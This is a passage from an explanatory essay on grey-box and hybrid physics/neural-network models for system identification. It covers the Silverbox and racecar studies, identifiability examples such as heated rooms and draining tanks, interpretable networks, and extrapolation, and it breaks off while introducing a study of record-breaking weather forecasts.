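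Noël and Schoukens (2018), in *Grey-box State-space Identification of Nonlinear Mechanical Vibrations*, extend the idea to structures that are linear except in one place, such as a loose joint. For a single mass on a spring that stiffens unevenly, Newton's law is

M d²y/dt² + D dy/dt + Ky = u − c₁y² − c₂y³

where y is the displacement and D is the damping. The left side is linear, and the nonlinear spring forces on the right look like two more inputs. The grey-box model is therefore a linear state-space model with y² and y³ as extra inputs:

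x[k+1] = Ax[k] + Bu[k] + E(y[k]², y[k]³), y[k] = Cx[k] + Du[k]

(D in the second equation is a matrix, not the damping.) This excludes nonlinear friction, as well as any product of displacement and velocity.

The estimation has two steps. The first treats the measured y² and y³ as known inputs and calculates all the matrices without a search. Noise in the measured displacement biases these estimates, so the second step uses them as the starting point for a search that minimises the simulation error.

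Noël and Schoukens compared this model with a black-box state-space model on the Silverbox circuit. The black-box model had a third-degree polynomial in its state equation, with all the cross products. They repeated the comparison on a 70 cm steel beam attached at one end to a thin beam that stiffens when it bends far. This time both models used fifth-degree polynomials.

| Plant | Model | Parameters | Search steps | Error on fresh data |
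|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverbox | Grey box | 13 | 1 | 0.001 V |
| Silverbox | Black box | 37 | 33 | Similar |
| Beam | Grey box | 35 | 12 | Similar, but about 1.8 times the black box's near resonance |
| Beam | Black box | 99 | 806 | Down to the noise level near resonance |

Both nonlinear models were very accurate, given that the Silverbox output had a root-mean-square value of 0.16 V and a linear model's error was 0.09 V. The grey box needed four parameters for the nonlinear part, compared with 28 for the black box. On the beam, the grey box needed eight and the black box 72. In an earlier paper, *A comparison of grey-box and black-box approaches in nonlinear state-space modelling*, Noël, Schoukens and Kerschen gave a black box about as many parameters as the grey box, and the black box's errors on the Silverbox were markedly larger.

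Within the range of the data, physics made the model smaller and the search quicker, but it did not make the predictions more accurate than those of a sufficiently large black box. This bears on the second premise, because someone who knew only the final errors on the Silverbox could not tell which model contained Newton's law.

The advance knowledge was also not purely physical, since some of it came from data. The designers of the Silverbox intended a cubic spring, but the model also includes a squared term because earlier experiments had found an asymmetry. For the beam, Noël and Schoukens chose the degree of the polynomial by comparing errors on validation data.

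### Adding a neural correction term

When the known equations leave something out and nobody can say what form it takes, an engineer can add a neural network:

dx/dt = f(x, u, θ) + NN(x, u)

In principle, this may rule out nothing, because a large enough network could cancel f and replace it. Modellers hope that f already explains most of the behaviour, so that the network has a smaller and simpler function to learn. Training can encourage small corrections by starting the network's output at zero or by penalising large corrections. Different values of θ, each paired with a different correction, can often fit the data about equally well, which makes θ harder to interpret.

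Dimitris Psichogios and Lyle Ungar published an early hybrid in 1992, also for a bioreactor. They put the network inside the physical equations instead of adding it to them. In simplified form, with X for the concentration of microbes, S for that of the substrate, F for the feed flow and V for the volume, the balance for the microbes is

dX/dt = NN(X, S) X − FX/V

The network supplies the growth rate. Nobody measures that rate directly, so training compares the predicted concentrations with the measured ones and carries the error back through the balance to adjust the network's weights. The balance determines how the feed dilutes the microbes, whatever growth rate the network outputs. Psichogios and Ungar reported that the hybrid needed significantly fewer training examples than a network without the balances.

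In *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, Zhou and Köhler (2026) report a test on data from a full-size autonomous racecar. The car's state consists of its forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The sensors measure all of these except the sideways speed, and the inputs are the steering angle and the throttle. The physical model treats each pair of wheels as one and has 16 unknown constants. Most of the uncertainty is in the tyre forces, which are modelled with a standard empirical curve called the Magic Formula, so even the physical model is partly a summary of older data.

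The grey-box model adds a neural network's output to the tyre forces. It still uses Newton's laws to compute the car's motion from those forces, so the network can change the car's speed only by changing the forces. The network's 1,380 weights bring the model's total to 1,396 parameters.

Because one state is unmeasured, the estimation nests one optimisation inside another. For each short window of data, the inner optimisation finds the states that best agree with the model and all the readings except the last, which the model then predicts. The outer optimisation adjusts the constants and weights to reduce the prediction error over all the windows. The network's last layer starts at zero, so training begins from the physical model alone.

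| Model of the racecar | Training error (×10⁻⁴) | Validation error (×10⁻⁴) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBNET, a black box | 3.16 | 32.5 | 3 min |
| Physical equations only | 4.24 | 4.10 | 2 h 50 min |
| Physical equations plus network | 2.92 | 2.84 | 23 h 40 min |
| Physical equations with constants set by a network | 2.20 | 2.62 | 4 min |

The neural correction reduced the mean squared error of one-step predictions on the validation data by about 31%, or about 17% in root-mean-square terms. The benefit is moderate, and a one-step test cannot show whether it would last in free run.

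SUBNET fitted the training data better than the physical equations did, but its validation error was ten times its training error. Some of this gap may be because Zhou and Köhler gave SUBNET only three states, to match the physical model. They acknowledge that more states might help. They also repeated the exercise on simulated data, using a physical model whose structure was exactly right, which is never the case for a real car. The physical model's validation error was then about 200,000 times smaller than SUBNET's.

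The lowest validation error came from another kind of hybrid, in which a network uses recent states and inputs to keep updating the constants of the physical equations. Zhou and Köhler suggest that this approach suits a car whose behaviour changes over time, whereas their own model keeps its constants fixed. If they are right, the neural correction in their model was partly compensating for constants that should have varied, and a better physical description might have made some of that correction unnecessary.

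### Networks that obey a law, and networks penalised for breaking one

A conservation law can restrict a network even when nobody knows the detailed equations. Sam Greydanus and colleagues introduced Hamiltonian neural networks in 2019 for systems such as a frictionless pendulum. The network does not calculate the motion directly. It calculates one number, H(q, p), from the position q and the momentum p, and the motion follows from Hamilton's equations:

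dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The chain rule then gives

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

H therefore stays constant whatever the weights are, apart from small numerical solver errors, whereas it might gradually rise or fall in a free run of an unconstrained network. The network does not have to learn from the data that the pendulum never speeds up by itself. To train it, one differentiates H with respect to q and p and compares the resulting rates of change with the measured ones.

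This law is too strict for most plants, which lose energy to friction and receive it from their inputs. One remedy is to add both effects:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − D ∂H/∂p + u

With D positive, H cannot rise while u is zero. The basic method also requires measurements of the full state, so it would not apply to Zhou and Köhler's car, whose sideways speed is unmeasured.

Physics-informed neural networks, which Maziar Raissi and colleagues described in 2019, use a known equation as a penalty. The network represents the solution itself, which for the room is the temperature T as a function of time. Training minimises

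mean of (reading − T)² + λ × mean of [C dT/dt − (T_out − T)/R − P]²

The first average covers the thermometer readings. The second measures how much the network violates the heat balance at any times the engineer chooses, including times without readings. The search can adjust R and C along with the weights.

The penalty raises the training loss for curves that violate the heat balance, so a few readings may be enough to choose among the rest. It doesn't rule out any function completely. The engineer has to choose λ. If it is too small, the law has little effect, and if it is too large, a slightly wrong law overrides good readings.

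In this basic form, the trained network describes only one experiment. A new heating schedule has a different solution, so the network must be retrained, although the estimates of R and C carry over. For a room, the ordinary simulation method is simpler. Physics-informed networks are more attractive for partial differential equations, such as those for heat spreading through a wall, which can take a lot of work to solve repeatedly by other means.

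### What grey-box models cost

Grey-box modelling requires someone to supply the physics and often to keep making decisions during the fit. Bacher and Madsen argue that models of buildings cannot be selected purely by algorithm, because the modeller has to check at each stage whether the estimates are physically reasonable. Tohidi, Cali and colleagues (2022), in *From white-box to grey-box modelling of the heat dynamics of buildings*, point out that a large building needs many sensors over a long period, and that measurement cannot start until the building exists. They propose deriving the grey-box model from a white-box one instead. MathWorks' guide recommends the black-box approach when the physical laws are too difficult to write down.

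The search can be difficult even with very few unknowns. Suppose a structure vibrates for 100 cycles and only its natural frequency is unknown. If the first guess is wrong by much more than 1%, the simulation is out of step with the record long before the end. A small correction may not reduce the total error, so the search can stop at a false minimum. Noël and Schoukens largely avoided this problem because their first step gave them a good starting point. Hybrids with neural networks can also be slow to train. Zhou and Köhler made one part of the calculation up to 215 times faster for large networks, but their racecar model still took almost a day to train.

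The most serious risk is that the model's structure is wrong. In *Grey-box nonlinear state-space modelling for mechanical vibrations identification* (2016), Noël, Schoukens and Kerschen drove the Silverbox with a strong input and fitted a 15-parameter model with the same squared and cubic terms. Its error was about 4% of the signal and stayed above the noise level, especially near the resonance and around three times that frequency. They concluded that the two terms did not fully describe the circuit's nonlinearity. More data would not have fixed this, just as more batches from the simulated bioreactor would only have made the estimate of a constant growth rate more precise, even though the true rate was not constant.

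## Interpretability: when a parameter measures what it is named after

Kristensen and colleagues first fitted a single value for the growth rate in their bioreactor. The microbes' growth rate kept changing, so the parameter did not measure it, despite its name and unit. Engineers often choose grey-box models because they are "interpretable", and much of that advantage disappears if the parameters do not measure what they are named after.

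People use "interpretable" for at least three properties. A model is readable if a person can write out its equations and follow them. It is physically interpretable if its parameters correspond to quantities in the plant. Its behavior is foreseeable if a person can tell roughly what it will do without running it.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. The room's two-lag ARX equation is readable, but its coefficient of −1.6 does not correspond to any physical property of the house. The rule x[k+1] = 4x[k](1 − x[k]) is even shorter, but small errors in x roughly double at each step, so an error in the fifteenth decimal place spoils the forecast after about fifty steps. A neural network trained on the room may be unreadable, but anyone can predict that it will forecast a warmer room when the heater is turned up. People usually claim that grey-box models are physically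 interpretable, which is the hardest of the three properties to check by looking at the model.

### A feasible value can still be wrong

Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2021) call a model physically interpretable if its output behaves as physical principles require and every parameter that represents a physical quantity has a physically feasible value. An engineer can check both conditions without knowing the true parameter values, but a feasible value may still be far from the true one.

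They applied the definition to a choke valve, which regulates the flow from a petroleum well. Their mechanistic model calculates the flow of oil from the pressures, the upstream temperature, the valve opening and the composition of the mixture. It has six uncertain constants, including a discharge coefficient C_D that makes up for modelling errors. To see whether data could determine the constants, they generated noise-free flows from the model itself and then tried to recover the values they had used. Four of the six constants came out as follows (each figure is the median of several training runs):

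| Constant | True value | Expected value | Estimate from data alone | Estimate from data and expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil density (kg/m³) | 760 | 800 | 979 | 777 |
| Water density (kg/m³) | 1010 | 1025 | 1302 | 1027 |
| Molar mass of the gas (kg/mol) | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| C_D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Both fits had a prediction error of 0.0 on new data, although the first overestimated the density of water by 29%. This can happen because, in the flow equation, multiplying the densities of the oil, water and gas by the same factor s multiplies the predicted flow by √s, and dividing C_D by √s cancels that change. The first fit had densities about 1.29 times their true values and a C_D of 0.88, which is 1/√1.29. When Hotvedt and colleagues fixed C_D at its true value, the other constants converged to their true values.

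On a real valve nobody knows C_D. They therefore recommend giving each constant an expected value μ and a standard deviation σ in advance, and minimising

Σ (measured flow − predicted flow)² + Σ (σ_ε²/σ²)(estimate − μ)²

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The second sum, which runs over the constants, penalises estimates that stray from expectation. It produced the last column of the table, which is much closer to the truth. It could do so because the expectations were fairly good to begin with.

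They then used production data from six wells on the Edvard Grieg field, keeping the latest three months for testing. A hybrid model, in which a neural network replaced the assumed relation between valve opening and flow area, had a median error of 9.1%, compared with 14.0% for the mechanistic model. Most of the constants stayed feasible. But both models estimated the density of water as 1025 kg/m³ in every well, exactly the value expected in advance, so the data had evidently added almost nothing to that assumption. In some wells the learned flow area dropped to zero instead of growing as the valve opened, a fault that checking the constants for feasibility would not have revealed. Those wells lacked measurements in part of the valve's range.

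### What the data can determine

A parameter is identifiable if good enough data would allow only one value for it. Engineers distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free records from the assumed equations would determine it. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy record available determines it closely enough to be useful. More or better data of the same kind can make a parameter practically identifiable only if it is already structurally identifiable.

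The heated room becomes structurally non-identifiable with one small change. Suppose that P is the power of the fuel burned in a gas boiler, and that only a fraction e of it reaches the room:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + eP

The hourly coefficients are now a = e^(−1/(RC)), b = eR(1 − a) and c = 1 − a. The unknowns e, R and C appear in them only in the combinations RC and eR. A perfectly efficient boiler (e = 1) in a room with R = 5 K/kW and C = 4 kWh/K gives RC = 20 hours and eR = 5 K/kW. So does a boiler with e = 0.8 in a room with R = 6.25 K/kW and C = 3.2 kWh/K. The two models therefore make identical forecasts for every heating schedule and all weather, both one step ahead and in free run.

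A general test leads to the same conclusion. Hotvedt and colleagues use a sensitivity matrix, which has one column per parameter showing how each prediction responds to a small change in it. If one column is a combination of the others, a change in that parameter can be cancelled by changes elsewhere. For the room,

e ∂T/∂e − R ∂T/∂R + C ∂T/∂C = 0

at every moment, so the test fails whatever the record contains.

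The owner of the house might care a good deal which model is right. In both models, keeping the room 15 K warmer than the air outside takes 3 kW of fuel. If e is 0.8, a perfect boiler would need only 2.4 kW, but if e is already 1, a new boiler would save nothing. Accurate forecasts of the room in its current state cannot show which value of e is correct, and this is a direct problem for the second premise.

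We could find R by adding a plug-in electric heater, but not by using a better thermometer or taking another winter of readings. The heater works because we know independently that essentially all the electricity it uses becomes heat in the room. With an extra 1 kW from it, the room settles 5 K higher if R is 5 and 6.25 K higher if R is 6.25. Once we know R, we can calculate e and C from eR and RC.

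The same problem occurs in a standard benchmark, the two tanks that drain one into the other. Donati (2026), in *Physics-informed identification of nonlinear dynamical systems*, uses the following physical equations, written here in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −k₁√x₁ + k₄u
dx₂/dt = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the water levels in the upper and lower tanks, and u is the input to the pump. With a correction term for overflow, the equations predicted the lower level well, with a free-run error of 0.260 V on validation data. The estimates of k₁ and k₂ were 0.076 and 0.027. Taken literally, these values suggest that water flowing out of the upper tank lowers the level there almost three times as fast as it raises the level in the lower tank.

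The sensor measures only the lower tank's level, so the unit of x₁, the upper tank's level, is arbitrary. Multiplying x₁ by s leaves the forecasts unchanged if k₁ is multiplied by √s, k₂ is divided by √s and k₄ is multiplied by s. The data therefore determine the product k₁k₂ but not k₁ or k₂ separately. If we assume the tanks have equal cross-sections and no water is lost between them, k₁ must equal k₂, and both are 0.045, close to the 0.042 estimated for k₃, the lower tank's outlet. The benchmark does not supply the true values, so nobody can check these figures against the real tanks.

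Practical failures are easier to fix. Suppose we know that the heater is perfect and that C is 4 kWh/K, and we want to find R. We heat the room at 1 kW, starting from the outdoor temperature. After three hours it has warmed by 0.70 K if R is 5 and by 0.72 K if R is 10, a difference that a thermometer reading in tenths can barely detect. Nearly all the heat has gone into warming the room and hardly any has escaped through the walls, so the temperature depends very little on R. After three days the room has warmed by 4.9 K if R is 5 and by 8.3 K if R is 10, which the same thermometer can easily distinguish.

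### When the equations are unknown too

So far only the constants have been unknown. In *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, Pan and Bölcskei (2026) study when the solutions of dx/dt = f(x) determine the whole function f. They assume that we can observe every state and that the system has no input, so their results apply to a favourable case.

For linear equations, it is enough to observe solutions from a set of starting points that spans the state space, meaning that every possible state is a weighted sum of them. Without such a set, some pairs of different equations are impossible to tell apart. One of their examples amounts to

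dx₁/dt = x₁, dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₂

and the same pair with 5x₁ in place of x₁ in the second equation. If x₁ starts at zero it stays there, and its effect on x₂ never shows, however long we watch.

For nonlinear equations, if f has a known limit on its steepness, the solutions that start in a region determine f within that region. Pan and Bölcskei prove that, in one dimension, two such functions can produce the same solutions from that region and still differ outside it.

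The amount of data required may also be enormous. Their bound implies that reducing the error in f by a factor of ten in a system with d states can take 10^(2d) times as many observed solutions, or ten thousand times as many for two states. Their simulations suggest that the estimate underlying this bound is pessimistic. For linear equations, d well-chosen solutions can be enough.

### Missing physics biases the parameters that remain

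An identifiable parameter can still mislead. Suppose that the heater is perfect again, but that a refrigerator and some lights, which the model omits, steadily add 0.5 kW. The true resistance is 5 K/kW. With the heater at 2 kW, the room settles 12.5 K above the outdoor temperature, and with the heater at 3 kW it settles 17.5 K above it. The model allows only

temperature difference = R × P

and least squares gives R = 5.96. The fitted temperatures are within 0.6 K of the measured ones, so the model might pass as a decent approximation, but it overstates the insulation by 19%. The omitted heat has distorted R, as unmodelled sunshine can.

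Changing the conditions can expose the error. At heater settings of 1 and 2 kW, the same procedure gives R = 6.5. A resistance that depends on the heater setting is not behaving like a property of the walls. An unchanged estimate is encouraging, but the missing effect may have changed in proportion to the heating.

Donati demonstrates this bias on a simulated satellite. The unknowns are the entries of its inertia matrix, which describes how the satellite resists being turned about each axis. A simplified model treated the satellite as symmetric and set the off-diagonal entries to zero, although the largest of them was about 8% of the largest diagonal entry. Over 100 runs from different starting guesses, the diagonal entries converged to wrong values. When Donati added a flexible correction term, the entries converged close to their true values, and the average mean squared error fell from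 6.0 × 10⁻³ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Some of that improvement may not be due to better physics. The complete model, which contained every entry, had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ in one parameterisation and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in another that repeated some entries. The physics was the same in both, so the ease of the numerical search clearly matters too.

The order of fitting also matters. Some engineers fit the physical constants first and then train a correction on the remaining errors. Donati points out that this leaves the bias in place, so the correction has to compensate for it. In the room, fixing R at 5.96 and correcting the forecasts afterwards may improve them, but R remains wrong. Estimating R and a constant offset together gives exactly R = 5 and an offset of 2.5 K, which is the warming due to 0.5 kW.

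### A correction term can take over the physics

A constant offset has little room to do harm. A neural correction term is far more flexible, and it can absorb effects that belong to the physical parameters. With temperatures measured from a constant outdoor temperature and a perfect heater, consider

C dT/dt = −T/R + P + NN(T)

Suppose the true R is 5 and nothing is missing from the physics. A fit with R = 5 and a correction of zero is exact, but a fit with R = 10 and a correction of −T/10 is also exact, because the total heat loss is still T/5. Any R fits equally well with a suitable correction. Adding the network has therefore made R structurally non-identifiable, and neither the forecasts nor the residuals will reveal this.

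The usual remedy is to penalise the correction. Donati writes the correction as a weighted sum of simple functions and adds the absolute values of the weights to the quantity being minimised. This kind of penalty tends to drive unnecessary weights to zero. In the room example, R = 10 requires a nonzero correction and R = 5 requires none, so the penalty favours R = 5, the correct value.

It does so on the assumption that the physical equations should explain as much as they can, which is not always right. In the house with the refrigerator, a very strong penalty removes the needed correction and brings back the estimate of 5.96, while a very weak one allows the correction to replace the physics. The engineer can choose the strength by testing predictions on fresh data, but the strength that predicts best may not give the best estimate of R.

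A penalty also cannot separate two effects that have the same form. Suppose that the walls lose 0.15 kW for each degree of temperature difference and that draughts lose another 0.05 kW. The model fits perfectly with R = 1/0.20 = 5 K/kW and no correction. But the resistance of the walls alone is 6.7 K/kW, so someone who used the estimate to decide on insulation would have the wrong figure. The parameter is identifiable, but it measures the heat loss of the whole house. To measure the heat loss of the walls alone, one would have to seal the gaps and repeat the measurement.

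Donati also proves that the error in the physical parameters is at most a weighted sum, with constant weights, of the sizes of the input noise, the measurement noise and the part of the missing physics that the correction fails to reproduce. The proof assumes that the parameters are locally identifiable and that the search starts near enough to the right solution. The bound implies that a correction that reproduces more of the missing physics permits more accurate parameters. It cannot show that a particular correction has captured the missing physics and nothing else, since the missing physics of a real plant is unknown.

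### Making black boxes readable

Another line of work starts from flexible models and tries to make the result readable. The best-known method is SINDy, short for "sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics". The user supplies a library of candidate terms, and the method looks for a short combination of them that reproduces the measured rates of change. For the boiler-heated room, with a constant outdoor temperature as zero, the library might contain 1, T, P, T², TP and P². One common procedure fits all six coefficients by least squares, discards the terms with small coefficients and fits the rest again. On clean data it should arrive at

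dT/dt = −0.05T + 0.25P

This model is about as readable as a model can be, but we still can't work out the boiler's efficiency, e, from its coefficients alone. The 0.05 is 1/(RC) and the 0.25 is e/C, so we would also need to know R or C.

SINDy needs a library that contains the right terms or good substitutes. It also needs measurements of every state, rates of change that are not swamped by noise, and variables in which the equation is short. For example, a cubic spring force is the single term x³ when x is the position. If the states were instead the sum and difference of position and velocity, the same force would expand into four terms, and a search for short equations might well miss it.

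Symbolic regression doesn't need a fixed library. It builds formulas from operations such as addition, multiplication and the sine, and typically returns a list of them, from short and rough to long and accurate. Gonzalez and Lara (2025), in *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems*, note that symbolic regression takes a lot of computing and often finds several equally valid solutions. The user still has to choose the operations and decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. If two formulas fit equally well, it is reasonable to prefer the shorter one, but the data have not shown that it is the law of the plant.

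Pan and Bölcskei class SINDy and symbolic regression as white-box methods because they produce explicit equations. These equations are readable, but they come from data and a search procedure, so they lack the independent support that a known physical law would give them.

### Networks built from curves

A third approach keeps the neural network but restricts it to parts that a person can plot. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network builds a function of many variables by adding and composing adjustable curves, each with a single input. Cruz, Renczes and colleagues (2025), in *State-Space Kolmogorov Arnold Networks for Interpretable Nonlinear System Identification*, added such a network to a linear state-space model and penalised its parameters to keep it simple. They compared its errors on test data with published results:

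| Model | Silverbox (V) | Wiener-Hammerstein (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0135 | 0.0562 |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold state-space | 0.0039 | 0.0114 |
| SUBNET | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Polynomial state-space | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

The readable model is clearly better than a linear one, but its error is 13 times that of the best black box on the Silverbox and 57 times on the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit. Cruz and colleagues present this loss of accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability. Part of the loss may be due to the model's design and training, since Noël and Schoukens's grey-box model of the Silverbox was about as accurate as their black box.

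The network does show the shape of the nonlinearity. On the Silverbox, the curve that changes the velocity was close to a cubic function of position, with a small squared term that matches the circuit's known asymmetry. The curve that changes the position was nearly flat. Varying the velocity and the input did not alter this pattern. On the Wiener-Hammerstein circuit, the learned curve rose in a nearly straight line and then levelled off, which is the effect the circuit's diode should have.

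Cruz and colleagues supplied much of this structure themselves. For the second circuit, they specified two three-state linear blocks with a curve between them, and initialized the blocks using information about the actual filters. Training had to find the shape of a curve whose place in the circuit was already known. Even then, the curve's scale is not identifiable. If we double the gain of the first block and stretch the curve's horizontal axis by two, the output stays the same, so the plot shows that the circuit saturates but not at what voltage.

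Gonzalez and Lara start from more specific equations. They consider mechanical systems of two kinds:

d²x/dt² + f₁(x) dx/dt + f₂(x) = F
d²x/dt² + f₃(dx/dt) + f₄(x) = F

F is a known external force. In the first family the friction coefficient depends on position, and in the second the friction force depends on velocity. A separate neural network represents each unknown function, called a characteristic curve, and training adjusts both networks until the left side of the equation reproduces F.

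This arrangement avoids the worst of the ambiguity in ordinary neural state-space models, and the fitted curves have a physical interpretation even though the weights do not. Two training runs may end with very different weights, but if both fit perfectly and the data cover enough combinations of position and velocity, they must give the same f₁ and f₂. In the second family, the only ambiguity is a constant that can move between f₃ and f₄, and requiring f₄ to be zero at x = 0 removes it.

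On a simulated van der Pol oscillator, whose curves are simple polynomials, SINDy and an ordinary polynomial fit worked slightly better than the networks. The networks did much better on dry friction, where the force jumps when the motion reverses, because polynomials oscillate around such a jump. Over 900 simulations, the networks had an average error of 0.003, while the two polynomial methods had errors of about 0.15, even with the test forces chosen to keep the motion within the training range. Standard SINDy, without the restriction to one of the two families, had produced spurious terms and errors above a million.

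These results come from noise-free simulations in which position, velocity and acceleration were all available, and Gonzalez and Lara leave noise to future work. They also fix the coefficient of the acceleration at 1, which amounts to knowing the mass. Most importantly, the curves represent friction and stiffness only if the plant belongs to the chosen family. Both families can fit the same training data with a small error, so one of the "friction" curves may not describe the plant's friction. In their tests, only the correct family reproduced the motion in free run under a new force.

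## Extrapolation: how each kind of model behaves outside its data

In Gonzalez and Lara's tests, the wrong family of equations fitted the training data and then failed under a new force. Extrapolation is the use of a model under conditions that its data did not cover. Engineers often want a model for this purpose. For example, the owner of a water tank would like to know what will happen in a flood before one occurs.

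A model can leave its data in four main ways:

| Departure | Example | What held-out data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Larger signals | A tank whose level has stayed between 1 and 2 m fills to 4 m | The error, if the engineer fits the model to the lower levels and tests it on the higher ones |
| A new combination of familiar values | Full heating on a warm day, in a room whose heater ran hard only in cold weather | The error, if the record includes a few such days and the engineer reserves them for testing |
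| A new operating regime | The water reaches an overflow pipe | Nothing, unless the record includes an overflow |
| An intervention | Someone insulates the walls, or takes control of the heater away from its thermostat | Nothing, unless someone did the same during the record |

Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, either a random share of the record or its last few weeks. These data tend to resemble the rest, so a low error on them shows only that the model predicts well under similar conditions.

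New combinations are easy to overlook because every signal is within its usual range. If we plot heating power against outdoor temperature for every hour of a winter, the points form a sloping band, with none in the corner for full heating on a warm day. We could draw the convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents, around the points and treat everything outside it as extrapolation. With many variables, however, nearly every new point falls outside the hull. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, therefore use a simpler and stricter rule, which counts a point as extrapolation only if at least one variable is beyond its own past range. This rule would miss the warm day with full heating.

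### A draining tank

Water leaves a tank through a hole in the bottom at a rate proportional to the square root of the level. In suitable units, the outflow is q = √h. Suppose that the record covers only levels between 1 and 2. A black-box modeller might draw a straight line through the values at the two ends,

q = 1 + 0.414(h − 1)

or a parabola through the values at 1, 1.5 and 2. Both fit well, and the parabola fits better. Its largest error between levels 1 and 2 is about 0.1%, compared with 1.5% for the line. Outside that range they behave as follows:

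| Level | True outflow | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 (38% too high) | 0.60 (19% too high) |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.24 (12% too high) | 1.82 (9% too low) |
| 9 | 3.00 | 4.31 (44% too high) | 0.36 (88% too low) |

Both models predict that water will flow out of an empty tank. The parabola is the more accurate model slightly outside the data but much the less accurate at level 9. Its predicted outflow peaks at about level 4.4, and above that it predicts that a fuller tank drains more slowly. The parabola would do better in a test on held-out data between levels 1 and 2, and it is the better choice for that range, but the test would not reveal this error at higher levels.

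Other black-box models fail differently outside their data. Far from the data, the output of a network of tanh functions flattens to a constant, while that of a network built from straight-line pieces continues in a straight line. A Gaussian process with one of the usual smooth kernels returns to its starting assumption, which is often the average of the data. In each case, the behaviour comes from the mathematics of the chosen functions, not from the physics of the tanks.

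In free run the errors add up. If the tank has a cross-section of 1 and no inflow, it takes 2 time units to empty from level 1. The straight-line model predicts that it will be empty after 1.3 time units and that the level will then keep falling below zero.

A grey-box model has the form q = k√h. One accurate reading gives k = 1, after which the model is correct at every level in the table. It can also predict the effects of some interventions. An engineer who knows that k is proportional to the area of the hole can halve k to predict the effect of half-closing the drain, before anyone has measured it.

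Suppose the tank also has an overflow pipe at level 3, with an opening of the same size. Above that level the true outflow is about √h + √(h − 3), which is 3 at level 4. The square-root law still gives 2, a third too low. The straight line gives 2.24, which is closer, but only by luck. The pipe does not affect the record between levels 1 and 2, so to discover it someone has to look at the tank or fill it above level 3. Physical structure therefore extends a model's validity only to conditions where the mechanism it encodes is still the one at work.

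### Equal scores, different forecasts

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on data from other sources. In some of their experiments, networks that differed only in their random starting weights had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied noticeably on distorted ones.

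A thermostat can produce an extreme case. If we ignore the delays, the heated room settles at T = T_out + 5P. Suppose that the thermostat always chooses the heating power that keeps the room at exactly 20 °C. Then T_out + 5P equals 20 throughout the record, and

T = 20 + λ(T_out + 5P − 20)

fits every reading perfectly, whatever the value of λ. The truth is λ = 1. With λ = 0 the model ignores both the heater and the weather, and with λ = −1 it implies that heating cools the room. If someone switches the heater off when it is 5 °C outside, the three models predict 5 °C, 20 °C and 35 °C. Held-out data from the same thermostat could never separate them, however much of it there was. The two boilers that no record could tell apart at least led to the same forecasts, but here the ambiguity does practical harm as soon as someone intervenes.

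An engineer who starts from the heat balance has fixed λ at 1 in advance. Physical structure does not always remove the problem, though, and one of D'Amour and colleagues' own examples is a standard model of an epidemic:

dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

In the SIR model of an epidemic, almost everyone can catch the disease early on, so the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. Here β is the rate of transmission and D is the average length of an infection. If early case counts grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 5 days fits them, and so does β = 0.2 with D = 10 days. With the first pair, the model predicts that 6% of the population will be infected at the peak. With the second, the same equations predict 15%. Following some individual patients would give D, and the growth rate would then give β.

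### Tests on engineered plants

Svedlund and colleagues advise collecting data over the whole range in which a nonlinear black-box model will be used. This is practical with one input, but four inputs at ten levels each give 10,000 combinations, not counting the different orders in which they can occur.

In the Silverbox test whose signal exceeds the range of the training data, the model with cubic terms beat SUBNET because the circuit's spring stays roughly cubic as the signal grows. The square-root law does well in the tank for much the same reason.

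Gonzalez and Lara reduced the errors in simulations that went outside the training range by extending their learned curves in a straight line beyond the data. In the tank, a straight line from level 2 with the true curve's slope at that point would give an outflow of 2.12 at level 4, only 6% too high. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not capture the effect of an overflow pipe.

Evidence from plants in normal operation is harder to interpret. *Identifiability and physical interpretability of hybrid, gray-box models*, by Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland, reports errors on later data from choke valves ranging from 2.3% for the best hybrid to 68.3% for the worst mechanistic model, so known physics did not guarantee good forecasts. However, the comparison included no black box, and the later data may fall within the range of the earlier data. The learned flow areas are stronger evidence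 about extrapolation, because they fell to zero where measurements were missing. The learned part of a hybrid extrapolates like any other network, even when the equations around it are sound.

### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a much larger test. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) calculates forecasts from the differential equations of the atmosphere, with approximate formulas for processes too small for its grid. Learned models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are neural networks that predict the weather a few hours ahead from the present weather, and reach further ahead in free run. They are trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Their average scores are now often better than those of the physics-based forecasts.

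Zhang and colleagues compared the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. They looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2020 that were more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Over land they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring grid cells.

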